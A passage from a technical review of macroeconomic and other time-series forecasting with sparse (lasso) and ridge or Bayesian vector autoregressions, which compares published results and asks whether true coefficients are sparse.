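Unemployment depends on the rest of the economy in ways that its own past does not capture. Price series make up almost a third of the data set and gain almost nothing, which lowers the average gain. For stock prices, the historical mean forecast as well as any method, and the lasso's extra coefficients only added noise. A shared λ makes this worse, because the lasso cannot penalise the stock price equations more heavily than the unemployment equations.

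The maximum number of lags also affects accuracy. When Nicholson and colleagues raised it from four to 13, the lasso's error with ten series rose to 0.942, 9% above that of the univariate models. With 168 series, the lasso's error was still 3% below theirs.

The series were barely predictable at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, with 168 series, the lasso scored 1.059, the univariate models 1.064 and the historical mean 1.078. With ten series, the lasso did better than the univariate models, scoring 0.994 against 1.037. Eight quarters ahead, the univariate models did slightly better than the lasso with ten series, and the two were almost equal with 168.

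### Large Bayesian VARs

The three Bayesian VARs were the methods in the comparison most similar to ridge, which was not included by name. With 168 series, all three had errors at least 50% above those of the historical-mean forecast. This is hard to reconcile with the wider literature. According to the review *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022), Bayesian VARs with dozens or even hundreds of series have forecast well and improved on single-equation methods and factor models.

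One of the three was the method of Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), which had forecast well in their own tests. *Large Bayesian Vector Auto Regressions* forecasts employment, consumer prices and the Federal funds rate from 1971 to 2003, using 131 monthly US series and 13 lags. Each equation therefore has 1,703 lag coefficients, estimated from only ten years of data at a time.

"Large Bayesian Vector Autoregressions" used a version of the Minnesota prior and made it tighter for models with more series. It set each model's tightness so that all the models fitted the 1960s data equally well, then kept it fixed for the later forecasts. In ridge terms, the penalty was about 56 times as strong with 131 series as with seven.

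The table gives each model's MSFE divided by that of a random walk with drift, which predicts that a series will keep growing at its average rate.

| Forecast | Least squares, 7 series, 13 lags | Least squares, 7 series, lags by BIC | Bayesian, 7 series | Bayesian, 20 series | Bayesian, 131 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 7.56 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Consumer prices, 1 month | 5.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
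| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 6.39 | 1.21 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Employment, 12 months | 22.3 | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Consumer prices, 12 months | 21.0 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 47.1 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.93 |

Least squares with 13 lags forecast very poorly even with seven series, because it had to estimate 91 lag coefficients in each equation from ten years of monthly data. Using BIC to choose the number of lags fixed most of the problem. Compared with that version, the large Bayesian VAR cut the one-month-ahead forecast error by 39% for employment but by only 9% for consumer prices. Expanding the model to 20 series gave most of the benefit of adding series.

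Bańbura and colleagues improved the poor 12-month forecasts of the Federal funds rate by adding a second prior, which pulls the model towards a VAR in changes instead of levels. This lowered the large model's relative error for the funds rate from 1.93 to 0.92 and also improved its employment and price forecasts.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The choice of variables does not explain why the Bayesian VAR of Bańbura and colleagues forecast less accurately than the lasso in Nicholson and colleagues' comparison. Bańbura and colleagues scored three important series and Nicholson and colleagues scored all of them, but the Bayesian VAR did worse on the key series too. With 168 series, Nicholson and colleagues report lasso errors of 0.287 for GDP, 0.834 for consumer prices and 0.132 for the Federal funds rate, compared with 0.567, 1.043 and 0.526 for the Bayesian VAR.

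The centre of the prior is a more likely explanation. Bańbura and colleagues kept most series in levels and shrank the persistent ones towards a random walk, as is usual with the Minnesota prior. Nicholson and colleagues first transformed the series to make them stationary, then centred every coefficient on zero. Because the Bańbura method gives a series' own lags the same prior variance as the lags of other series (θ = 1 in the notation used earlier), centring everything on zero leaves a prior that doesn't favour a series' own past. A penalty strong enough to suppress 167 other series then also suppresses the series' own lags, although the univariate models show that these contain most of the useful information. The lasso can keep a series' own lags while setting the other coefficients to zero.

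The tuning also looks unsuccessful. As the prior tightens around zero, the forecasts approach the historical mean, which scored 1.053 with 168 series. The Bańbura method scored 1.587, so a tighter prior would have cut its error by about a third. Nicholson and colleagues chose the tightness by validation, but either the search did not include tight enough priors or the validation years, 1977 to 1992, favoured a looser prior than the calmer years that followed. Either way, the poor score is due to the penalty strength rather than to ridge-type shrinkage itself.

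Bańbura and colleagues also used a benchmark that was easier to beat, a random walk with drift. For a series measured in growth rates, this is the same as forecasting the historical mean. In the US quarterly comparison, the univariate models beat the historical mean by 38% for employment. Bańbura and colleagues did not test a univariate autoregression, so part of their large model's 54% gain for employment may come from the series' own past.

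### Ridge and sparse priors in the same study

*Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (Katz and Weiss, 2025) compared ridge with several Bayesian priors, including the horseshoe, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. In its hardest simulation, the true process had 20 series, one lag and 70% of its coefficients at zero, but the models allowed four lags and were fitted to 180 observations.

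Ridge forecast well there, with a squared error about 34% above the innovation variance. The horseshoe did better, with an error 17% above that variance, while the Bayesian lasso was 63% above it. A normal prior with variance 1 did worst at 75%, close to the 84% that the textbook formula gives for least squares. When the models had the correct single lag, all the methods forecast almost equally well.

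A normal prior is a form of ridge, so the gap between 34% and 75% comes mainly from penalty strength. Katz and Weiss fixed the ridge λ at 0.1 without tuning it. Under their printed objective, this λ would give nearly the same estimate as the normal prior, so their software must have scaled the penalty differently, making it much stronger. Penalty strength mattered more than the difference between ridge and the horseshoe.

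They also warn that ridge understates uncertainty, based on intervals for the coefficients, not the forecasts. In the hardest simulation, ridge's 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 84% of the time, and only 67% of the time when that coefficient was not zero. They calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample but misses the bias that shrinkage causes.

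The real-data comparison uses four quarterly Canadian series, with only the last four quarters held out for testing. Averaged over models with 1 to 12 lags, the root mean squared error was 0.51 for the horseshoe, 0.56 for ridge and 0.60 for the Bayesian lasso. Four series over four quarters give only 16 outcomes, which are too few to rank the methods. The Bayesian lasso estimate here is also not sparse, and the comparison omits least squares and univariate models.

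*Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) reports a longer test on real data, with forecasts of 21 quarterly US series from 1980 to early 2020. Each method's score is the sum, over all quarters, of the log probability density that its forecast gave to the actual outcome. This rewards an accurate forecast distribution as well as an accurate point forecast.

With four lags, a Minnesota prior whose tightness adapts to the data scored 18 points above one with fixed tightness. An ordinary horseshoe scored 39 points below the fixed prior, while a horseshoe with separate overall shrinkage for each lag, and for own lags and other series' lags, scored 54 points above the fixed prior. The adaptive Minnesota prior scored between the two horseshoes at every lag order from one to five. Three other sparse priors without this separate shrinkage beat the adaptive Minnesota prior with three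 lags but scored below it with four. The horseshoe that treats own lags separately scored highest with three to five lags, which fits the success of the own-other penalty in the quarterly contest.

None of these studies compares a tuned lasso, a tuned ridge regression, least squares and a univariate benchmark on the same real data. The available evidence that shrinkage forecasts better than plain least squares is much stronger than the evidence that the lasso forecasts better than ridge.

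### US inflation since 1990

In November 2026, Cubadda and colleagues published forecasts of US consumer price inflation that cover the pandemic and the inflation surge after it. They used 121 monthly series from 1960 to 2025. Each forecast comes from a single equation, which predicts inflation 1, 3, 6 or 12 months ahead from its four latest values and the current value of every other series. They refitted the equations on rolling windows of 360 or 492 months and chose λ by extended BIC.

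The main competitors were all sparse methods, so the study did not test ridge or a full VAR. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the benchmark, a univariate autoregression with one lag. Squaring an entry gives the ratio of MSFEs.

| Period | Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2019 | Lasso | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| | Adaptive lasso | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
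| | Broken adaptive ridge | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 2020–2021 | Lasso | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| | Adaptive lasso | 1.29 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| | Broken adaptive ridge | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| 2022–2025 | Lasso | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| | Adaptive lasso | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| | Broken adaptive ridge | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 0.98 |

Before the pandemic, broken adaptive ridge gave the best one-month-ahead forecasts, with an MSFE 26% below the benchmark's, compared with 12% for the lasso. Much of this lead came from the years between 2000 and 2010. The lasso was best in 2020 and 2021, and the adaptive lasso from 2022 on, but these periods cover only 24 and 48 months.

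A few very large forecast errors seem to explain the adaptive lasso's poor result during the pandemic. Its root mean squared error was 29% above the benchmark's, but its mean absolute error was 7% below.

Beyond one month, the methods mostly have the same error to two decimals. The most likely reason is that extended BIC removed almost every regressor at these horizons, which would leave all the methods with nearly the same forecast. Cubadda and colleagues suggest instead that inflation at longer horizons depends on many weak signals, which sparse methods handle less well. A ridge forecast would have helped test this.

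Even the one-month gains cannot be attributed entirely to the other series, because the sparse models could use four lags of inflation and the benchmark only one. A univariate model with four lags might have closed part of the gap.

### Oil, wind and household energy

A small VAR can also benefit from sparsity if it has many lags. Krüger and Ruths Sion (2019), in *Improving Oil Price Forecasts by Sparse VAR Methods*, forecast the real price of crude oil from 1994 to 2017 with monthly data on the price, world economic activity and oil production. Earlier studies often used 24 lags, which gives 72 lag coefficients per equation even with three series. Krüger and Ruths Sion found that such long fixed lags harm the forecasts.

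The lasso, the elastic net and SCAD substantially reduced forecast errors when the oil price was in logarithms. When all the series were in changes, they helped only at shorter horizons. Adding industrial production, exchange rates and financial series did not improve the forecasts further and sometimes made them worse.

Wind data suit sparse models because wind at one place depends mostly on recent wind nearby. *Regularized Estimation of High-Dimensional Matrix-Variate Autoregressive Models* (2024) uses wind speeds recorded every six hours at 289 points in the western Pacific. Its model replaces the 289 × 289 coefficient matrix with products of much smaller matrices. After training on 400 periods, the model forecast the next 80 more accurately with a lasso penalty than without one.

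*Vector Autoregressive Models with Spatially Structured Coefficients for Time Series* (2020) reports that an adaptive fused lasso forecast daily wind speeds over Saudi Arabia more accurately than both an unpenalised one-lag VAR and the assumption that tomorrow's wind will equal today's. But the test covers only three time points, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

The household energy data of Nicholson and colleagues provide a stronger test outside economics and show how the comparison changes with sample length. The 26 series cover energy use, temperature and humidity in one house, and the local weather. They were recorded every ten minutes for four and a half months, giving 19,735 observations. With six lags, each equation has 156 lag coefficients.

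On the full data set, Nicholson and colleagues forecast ten days, one step at a time. The lasso had an error of 0.632, while least squares with lags chosen by AIC and the Bańbura method both had an error of 0.641. With so many observations, neither the penalty nor its form made much difference. The univariate models had an error of 0.713, so using the other series lowered the error by 11%, more than in any of the US quarterly systems.

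They then split the data into ten periods of about two weeks and repeated the exercise in each. The lasso's error was now 23% to 78% lower than that of least squares, and the Bańbura method's error was between the two in every period. The lasso's gain over the univariate models was also larger than before, at 14% to 23%.

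## Whether the coefficients are really sparse

Sparse VARs often forecast well, which makes it tempting to conclude that each series really does depend on only a few others. That conclusion rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A sparse model forecasts at least as well as models that use every series.
2. It could not do so unless most of the true coefficients were zero or negligible.
3. The coefficients it keeps are the ones that are not negligible.
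4. The analyst would have reached the same result with the data expressed differently, for example with an interest rate spread in place of one of two interest rates.

Each step can fail.

### Exact and approximate sparsity

Exact sparsity means that most true coefficients are zero. Few economists believe this of an economy, where almost everything has some small effect on everything else, so lasso theory often assumes only approximate sparsity. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) defines coefficients as approximately sparse if, for some small $s$, the mean squared change in the forecast from keeping only the best $s$ regressors is at most of order $s/T$. This is about the error that least squares makes in estimating $s$ coefficients.

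Suppose the regressors are standardised and uncorrelated, the innovation variance is 1 and there are 200 observations. If the coefficients are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, halving each time, then dropping all but the first three changes the forecast by 0.005 in mean square. This is well below $s/T = 3/200 = 0.015$, where $s$ is the number of coefficients kept and $T$ is the number of observations, so the equation is approximately sparse. With 100 coefficients of 0.05 instead, one has to keep 34 before the mean square of the omitted part is as small as $s/T$.

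### Estimating how sparse a model should be

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tried to estimate the degree of sparsity instead of assuming it. They studied single regressions, not VARs, with a spike-and-slab prior like that of Heaps and colleagues. They estimate from the data both $q$, the share of regressors that enter, and $\gamma^2$, which controls how strongly the model shrinks their coefficients. The nonzero coefficients have a normal prior with variance $\sigma^2\gamma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance. Ridge is the special case $q=1$.

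The two settings have to be separate. If dropping regressors were the only way to reduce variance, the method would find sparsity almost by construction. Giannone and colleagues gave $q$ a uniform prior, and did the same for the share of variance that the $m$ regressors are expected to explain,

$$R^2=\frac{q\,m\,\gamma^2}{q\,m\,\gamma^2+1} .$$

With 100 regressors and $R^2=0.5$, the prior gives equal weight to a model in which all 100 enter with a typical coefficient of 0.1σ and one in which five enter with a typical coefficient of 0.45σ.

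They applied the method to six well-known data sets.

| Outcome | Regressors | Observations | Estimated share that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production growth | 130 | 659 months | most likely about 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | most likely 1 |
| US stock market return above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | most likely 1, but almost any value fits |
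| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | about 1.4 million | between the extremes |
| US murder rates | 284 | 576 state-years | very low |
| US court rulings on takings of property | 138 | 312 circuit-years | most likely 1 |

Only the murder data gave a clearly sparse model. One regressor, the square of income, appeared in 65% of the posterior draws, and the next most frequent appeared in about 10%. The industrial production regression is the closest to an equation of a large VAR. Its typical model includes about 30 of the 130 regressors, but the set changes from draw to draw, and no regressor was consistently left out. Many of the regressors carry similar information. If the equations of a VAR behaved like this, an analyst could estimate roughly how many arrows point to each series in the Granger-causal graph, but not which series they come from.

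The forecasts are also evidence against the first step of the argument. Giannone and colleagues re-estimated the models on part of each data set and predicted the rest. Restricting the method to five or ten regressors made the predictions worse for every outcome except murder rates. The single best small model usually predicted worse than an average over many small ones. Single models chosen by the lasso and other selection methods beat the average over models of all sizes in only a few cases, and only slightly. Part of that average's advantage comes from averaging rather than from density, since averaging helped the small models too.

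### How much the prior decides

Fava and Lopes (2020) argue in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the result depends on the normal prior on the nonzero coefficients. Under that prior, a model that includes a regressor with a tiny coefficient fits almost as well as one that excludes it, so a regressor that contributes almost nothing can have a high inclusion probability.

They repeated the analysis with a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution they had used before, on all the data sets except the one for individual stocks. With four degrees of freedom, the number of regressors with an inclusion probability above 50% fell from 106 to 30 for the court rulings. For industrial production, only seven of the 130 regressors exceeded 50%. For growth across countries, the probabilities fell but their ranking hardly changed, and the murder data stayed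 sparse.

Although only seven regressors have an inclusion probability above 50%, the average model could contain many more. If the other 123 each had a probability of 20%, it would contain about 25 of them.

In another experiment, Fava and Lopes added two regressors of pure random noise to each data set. The method included them 2% and 4% of the time for murder rates, between 12% and 21% of the time for industrial production and the court rulings, 55% and 56% for growth across countries, and 48% and 71% for the stock market. Fava and Lopes see this as a bias towards dense models. But a uniform prior on $q$ gives every regressor a 50% chance of inclusion, so figures near 50% may only mean that data on 90 countries or 68 years contain little information. They also drew the random regressors only once.

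Fava and Lopes agree with Giannone and colleagues that nobody should assume sparsity in economic data without evidence. They dispute only whether this prior can show that sparsity is absent.

Luis Gruber and Gregor Kastner found a similar dependence on the prior in whole VARs. In *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, they measured the sparsity of $n$ coefficients $a_1,\dots,a_n$ by

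$$H=\frac{\sqrt n-\sum_j|a_j|\Big/\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\sqrt n-1} ,$$

which is 0 if all the coefficients have the same absolute size and 1 if only one is nonzero. In a two-lag VAR for 21 US series, the first-lag coefficients between different series had an average score of 0.60 under an adaptive Minnesota prior and 0.83 under the horseshoe. The data were the same, so the prior accounts for the difference.

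Their simulations suggest that wrongly assuming sparsity can add less error than wrongly assuming that most coefficients are nonzero. With 20 series and 200 observations, they compared the adaptive Minnesota prior with a horseshoe prior that shrinks own lags separately. When only 10% of the effects between series were nonzero, the Minnesota prior's coefficient error was 2.3 times the horseshoe's. When 80% were nonzero, its error was only 5% lower than the horseshoe's. But those effects averaged just 0.01, so treating them as zero added little error. The result also depended on shrinking own lags separately, since an ordinary horseshoe had an error 32% above the Minnesota prior's.

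On the real data, the ranking changed over time. The adaptive Minnesota prior was very competitive until the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the sparse priors with separate shrinkage for own lags did much better afterwards. Gruber and Kastner also averaged the models, giving more weight to those that had recently forecast well. This average was practically never worse than any single model.

### Good forecasts from dense equations

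The true coefficients may be dense even where a sparse model forecasts well. For example, suppose two equations each have 100 standardised regressors that are exactly uncorrelated in a sample of 200 observations, and an innovation variance of 1. One equation has a single nonzero coefficient of 0.5, while in the other all 100 coefficients are 0.05. The regressors explain a fifth of the variance in both. The table shows how much the expected squared forecast error exceeds the innovation variance when ridge and the lasso each use their best λ.

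| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | All set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.5 | 50% | 17% | 3% | 25% |
| One hundred of 0.05 | 50% | 17% | 23% | 25% |

All 100 coefficients in the dense equation are equally large, but the lasso keeps only about 30 of them. In a second sample it would again keep about 30, and about nine of those would be the same as in the first. Its estimation error is still less than half that of least squares, so beating least squares is not evidence of sparsity. Comparing the lasso with well-tuned ridge is more informative, because the lasso does much better than ridge in the sparse equation and worse in the dense one.

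The number of coefficients that the lasso keeps is also a poor guide to how many are really nonzero. Giannone and colleagues simulated regressions of the same size and fitted the lasso with a λ taken from lasso theory. The lasso's estimate of sparsity was reasonable only when few coefficients were nonzero and the regressors explained much of the outcome. When all 100 were nonzero, the lasso made the model look far too sparse. In the dense example above, this λ would be about 0.27, and the lasso would usually keep no coefficients.

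Nicholson and colleagues' fourth scenario is the earlier 40-series simulation with no zero coefficients. The lasso's MSFE there was 0.463, compared with 0.493, 0.527 and 0.574 for the three Bayesian VARs. The own-other penalty had the lowest, at 0.440. A method that sets coefficients to zero can therefore forecast best even when none of them is zero. But many of the coefficients in this design are small, so it is less dense than the example with 100 equal ones. The Bayesian VARs' results also depend on how well their priors were tuned, and a model that adds common factors to a small VAR came within 4% of the lasso's MSFE.

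The proof that the lasso's error stays small helps to explain these results. Its starting inequality does not assume sparsity. If λ is at least as large as every sample covariance between a regressor and the innovation, that inequality gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t (x_t'v)^2\ \le\ 4\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j| ,$$

where $v$ again holds the errors in the lasso coefficients. The number of nonzero coefficients does not appear. The in-sample error is small whenever the absolute coefficients have a small sum, whether a few large ones or many tiny ones make it up.

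In *Bad estimation, good prediction*, Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) argue that in gene expression data a few unobserved variables, such as biological pathways, drive both the measured genes and the outcome. Each gene then contains some information about the pathways, so the best linear prediction can have a nonzero coefficient on every gene. But they prove that the sum of the absolute coefficients stays bounded as the number of genes grows. They also derive a sharper bound on the in-sample prediction error, and this bound falls as more genes are added.

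They simulated three unobserved variables, 100 observations and up to 10,000 regressors. As the number of regressors rose, the lasso's predictions improved and its coefficients moved further from the true ones. They also found non-overlapping sets of regressors that predicted about equally well, both in simulations and in data on breast cancer patients. Their observations are independent, so the theorem does not cover VARs.

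### One common factor fills the matrix

A VAR can be dense for the same reason. Suppose that 20 series share one unobserved factor $f_t$:

$$y_{i,t}=f_t+e_{i,t} .$$

The factor carries over 0.9 of its value to the next period, and each remainder $e_{i,t}$ carries over 0.3 of its own. The factor and the remainders are independent and have variance 1, so no series affects any other. But each series is a noisy reading of the factor, and the best forecast from one lag combines all the readings. Its coefficient matrix is

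$$A_1=0.3\,I+\frac{0.6}{k+1}\,J ,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones. With 20 series, each own coefficient is about 0.33 and each of the other 380 is about 0.029. The Granger-causal graph has every possible arrow.

| Series whose last value the forecaster uses | Error variance |
|---|---|
| The series itself | 1.28 |
| The series itself and any four others | 1.16 |
| All 20 | 1.12 |

Any four arrows give about three quarters of the possible improvement. There are 3,876 possible sets of four, so which arrows the lasso draws depends largely on sampling noise. A sparse forecast can remain good in a large system because the absolute values of the coefficients in an equation sum to less than 0.9, however many series share the factor.

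If the coefficients are not sparse, the arrows that the lasso keeps are still correct by Granger's definition, because each of those series improves the forecast a little. But an analyst can no longer take a missing arrow to mean that one series does not help to predict another. It means only that the series adds little to the ones already chosen, and a new sample could reverse the choice.

### Sparsity depends on how the variables are expressed

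Suppose a series depends on the gap between a long and a short interest rate, with a coefficient of 0.5. A model that contains the short rate and the gap needs one nonzero coefficient, while a model that contains the two rates needs two, 0.5 and −0.5. Least squares gives the same forecasts with either model, but the lasso does not, because its penalty on the true coefficients is twice as large in the second.

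Kolesár and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in three published studies that each used the lasso or a related method to estimate a single effect with many controls. They changed only details that leave least squares unaffected, such as which category of a set of dummy variables to omit. One of the studies tests whether deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The original estimate was 0.548. Dropping different redundant columns gave estimates from 0.242 to 0.657, with standard errors of about 0.15. The least squares estimate was 0.118.

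They also devised two tests of approximate sparsity for data with fewer regressors than observations. One compares the squared residuals of the lasso and least squares. If the true model is sparse, least squares should fit better only by the amount expected from its extra coefficients fitting noise. The other compares the two methods' estimates of the effect, which should then differ only by sampling error. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes in the three studies. For five of these outcomes, every alternative coding they tried still led to a rejection.

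One of these studies uses the same US crime data as Giannone and colleagues, the only data in which they found sparsity. Kolesár and colleagues rejected sparsity for at least two of the three crime measures. The results may be compatible, because Giannone and colleagues looked only at murder. Kolesár and colleagues also tested a separate requirement, that a few controls are enough to predict the abortion rate, the supposed cause in that study.

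They advise using least squares unless the number of regressors is close to the number of observations. In their setting, assuming sparsity lowers the variance of the estimated effect by a fraction of at most about $m/T$, the ratio of regressors to observations. For the 30 stocks in the earlier volatility study, with 90 regressors and 2,236 days, the standard error would fall by only about 2%. With 40 quarterly US series and four lags, it could fall by as much as 58%. The advice therefore suits small VARs with long samples, but it may not carry over to time series at all, because the theory behind the tests assumes independent errors and regressors unaffected by past errors.

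### Removing the factors first

If sparsity depends on how the variables are expressed, an analyst can look for a form in which it is more plausible. In the example with 20 series, the coefficient matrix is full only because every series contains the factor. Removing the factor leaves remainders with the coefficient matrix $0.3\,I$ and no arrows between them.

In *FNETS*, Barigozzi, Cho and Owens (2022) found signs of such factors in the daily volatility of 46 US financial companies. The largest eigenvalue of the long-run covariance matrix grew in proportion to the number of companies included. A common factor produces this growth, which the usual theory for sparse VARs rules out. When they fitted a five-lag VAR by ridge regression without removing the factors, significance tests showed no sparse pattern.

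Their model splits the data into a common part, driven by present and past values of a few shocks, and a remainder that follows a sparse VAR. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the common part's share of the autocovariances, the covariances between current and past values, and subtract it. This uses principal components, the weighted combinations of the series that capture most of their joint variation, computed separately at each frequency.
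2. Estimate the VAR coefficients of the remainder from the autocovariances that are left, with a lasso penalty.
3. Forecast the two parts separately and add the forecasts.

Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2021), in *Bridging factor and sparse models*, use a simpler sequence. They remove the effects of known variables such as trends, estimate factors from what is left, and then run a lasso among the remainders after removing the factors. If the coefficients were known, a forecast using both the factors and these remainders would be at least as accurate as one using only the factors or only the original series, because it uses all the information in either. Estimation error can still make it less accurate.

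Removing factors also makes it easier for the lasso to select the right regressors. In the 20-series example, any two series have a correlation of 0.5. If an equation had nine relevant regressors with positive coefficients, the quantity in the irrepresentable condition would be 0.9 for every irrelevant regressor, close to the limit of 1. If the regressors were the remainders instead, it would be zero.

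Barigozzi and colleagues compared forecasts for the trading days of 2012, fitting each model to the previous 252 days. The table gives the squared error summed over the 46 companies, divided by the sum of their squared values on the same day.

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Barigozzi and colleagues, simpler factor forecast | 0.726 | 0.603 |
| Barigozzi and colleagues, general factor forecast | 0.747 | 0.641 |
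| Univariate autoregressions | 0.757 | 0.651 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.762 | 0.624 |

The best version had a mean error 4% below that of the univariate models. Barigozzi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they forecast the common part. The comparison includes neither a sparse VAR without factors nor a factor model without the sparse part, so it does not show whether the sparse part helped. Fan and colleagues do report a benefit from the sparse part in macroeconomic data, where factors combined with a sparse regression strongly outperformed a regression on principal components alone.

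An arrow from series $j$ to series $i$ now means that the part of $j$ not explained by the factors helps to predict the corresponding part of $i$. This graph for the financial companies had few arrows in the year to February 2007 and many more in the following year, when banks became prominent in it.

The adjustment can remove false arrows caused by a hidden driver that affects most of the series, but not those caused by a driver that affects only two or three. It can also remove real arrows. If a central bank's interest rate affects nearly every series in the system, its influence looks like a common factor, and the adjustment may remove many of the arrows from the interest rate.
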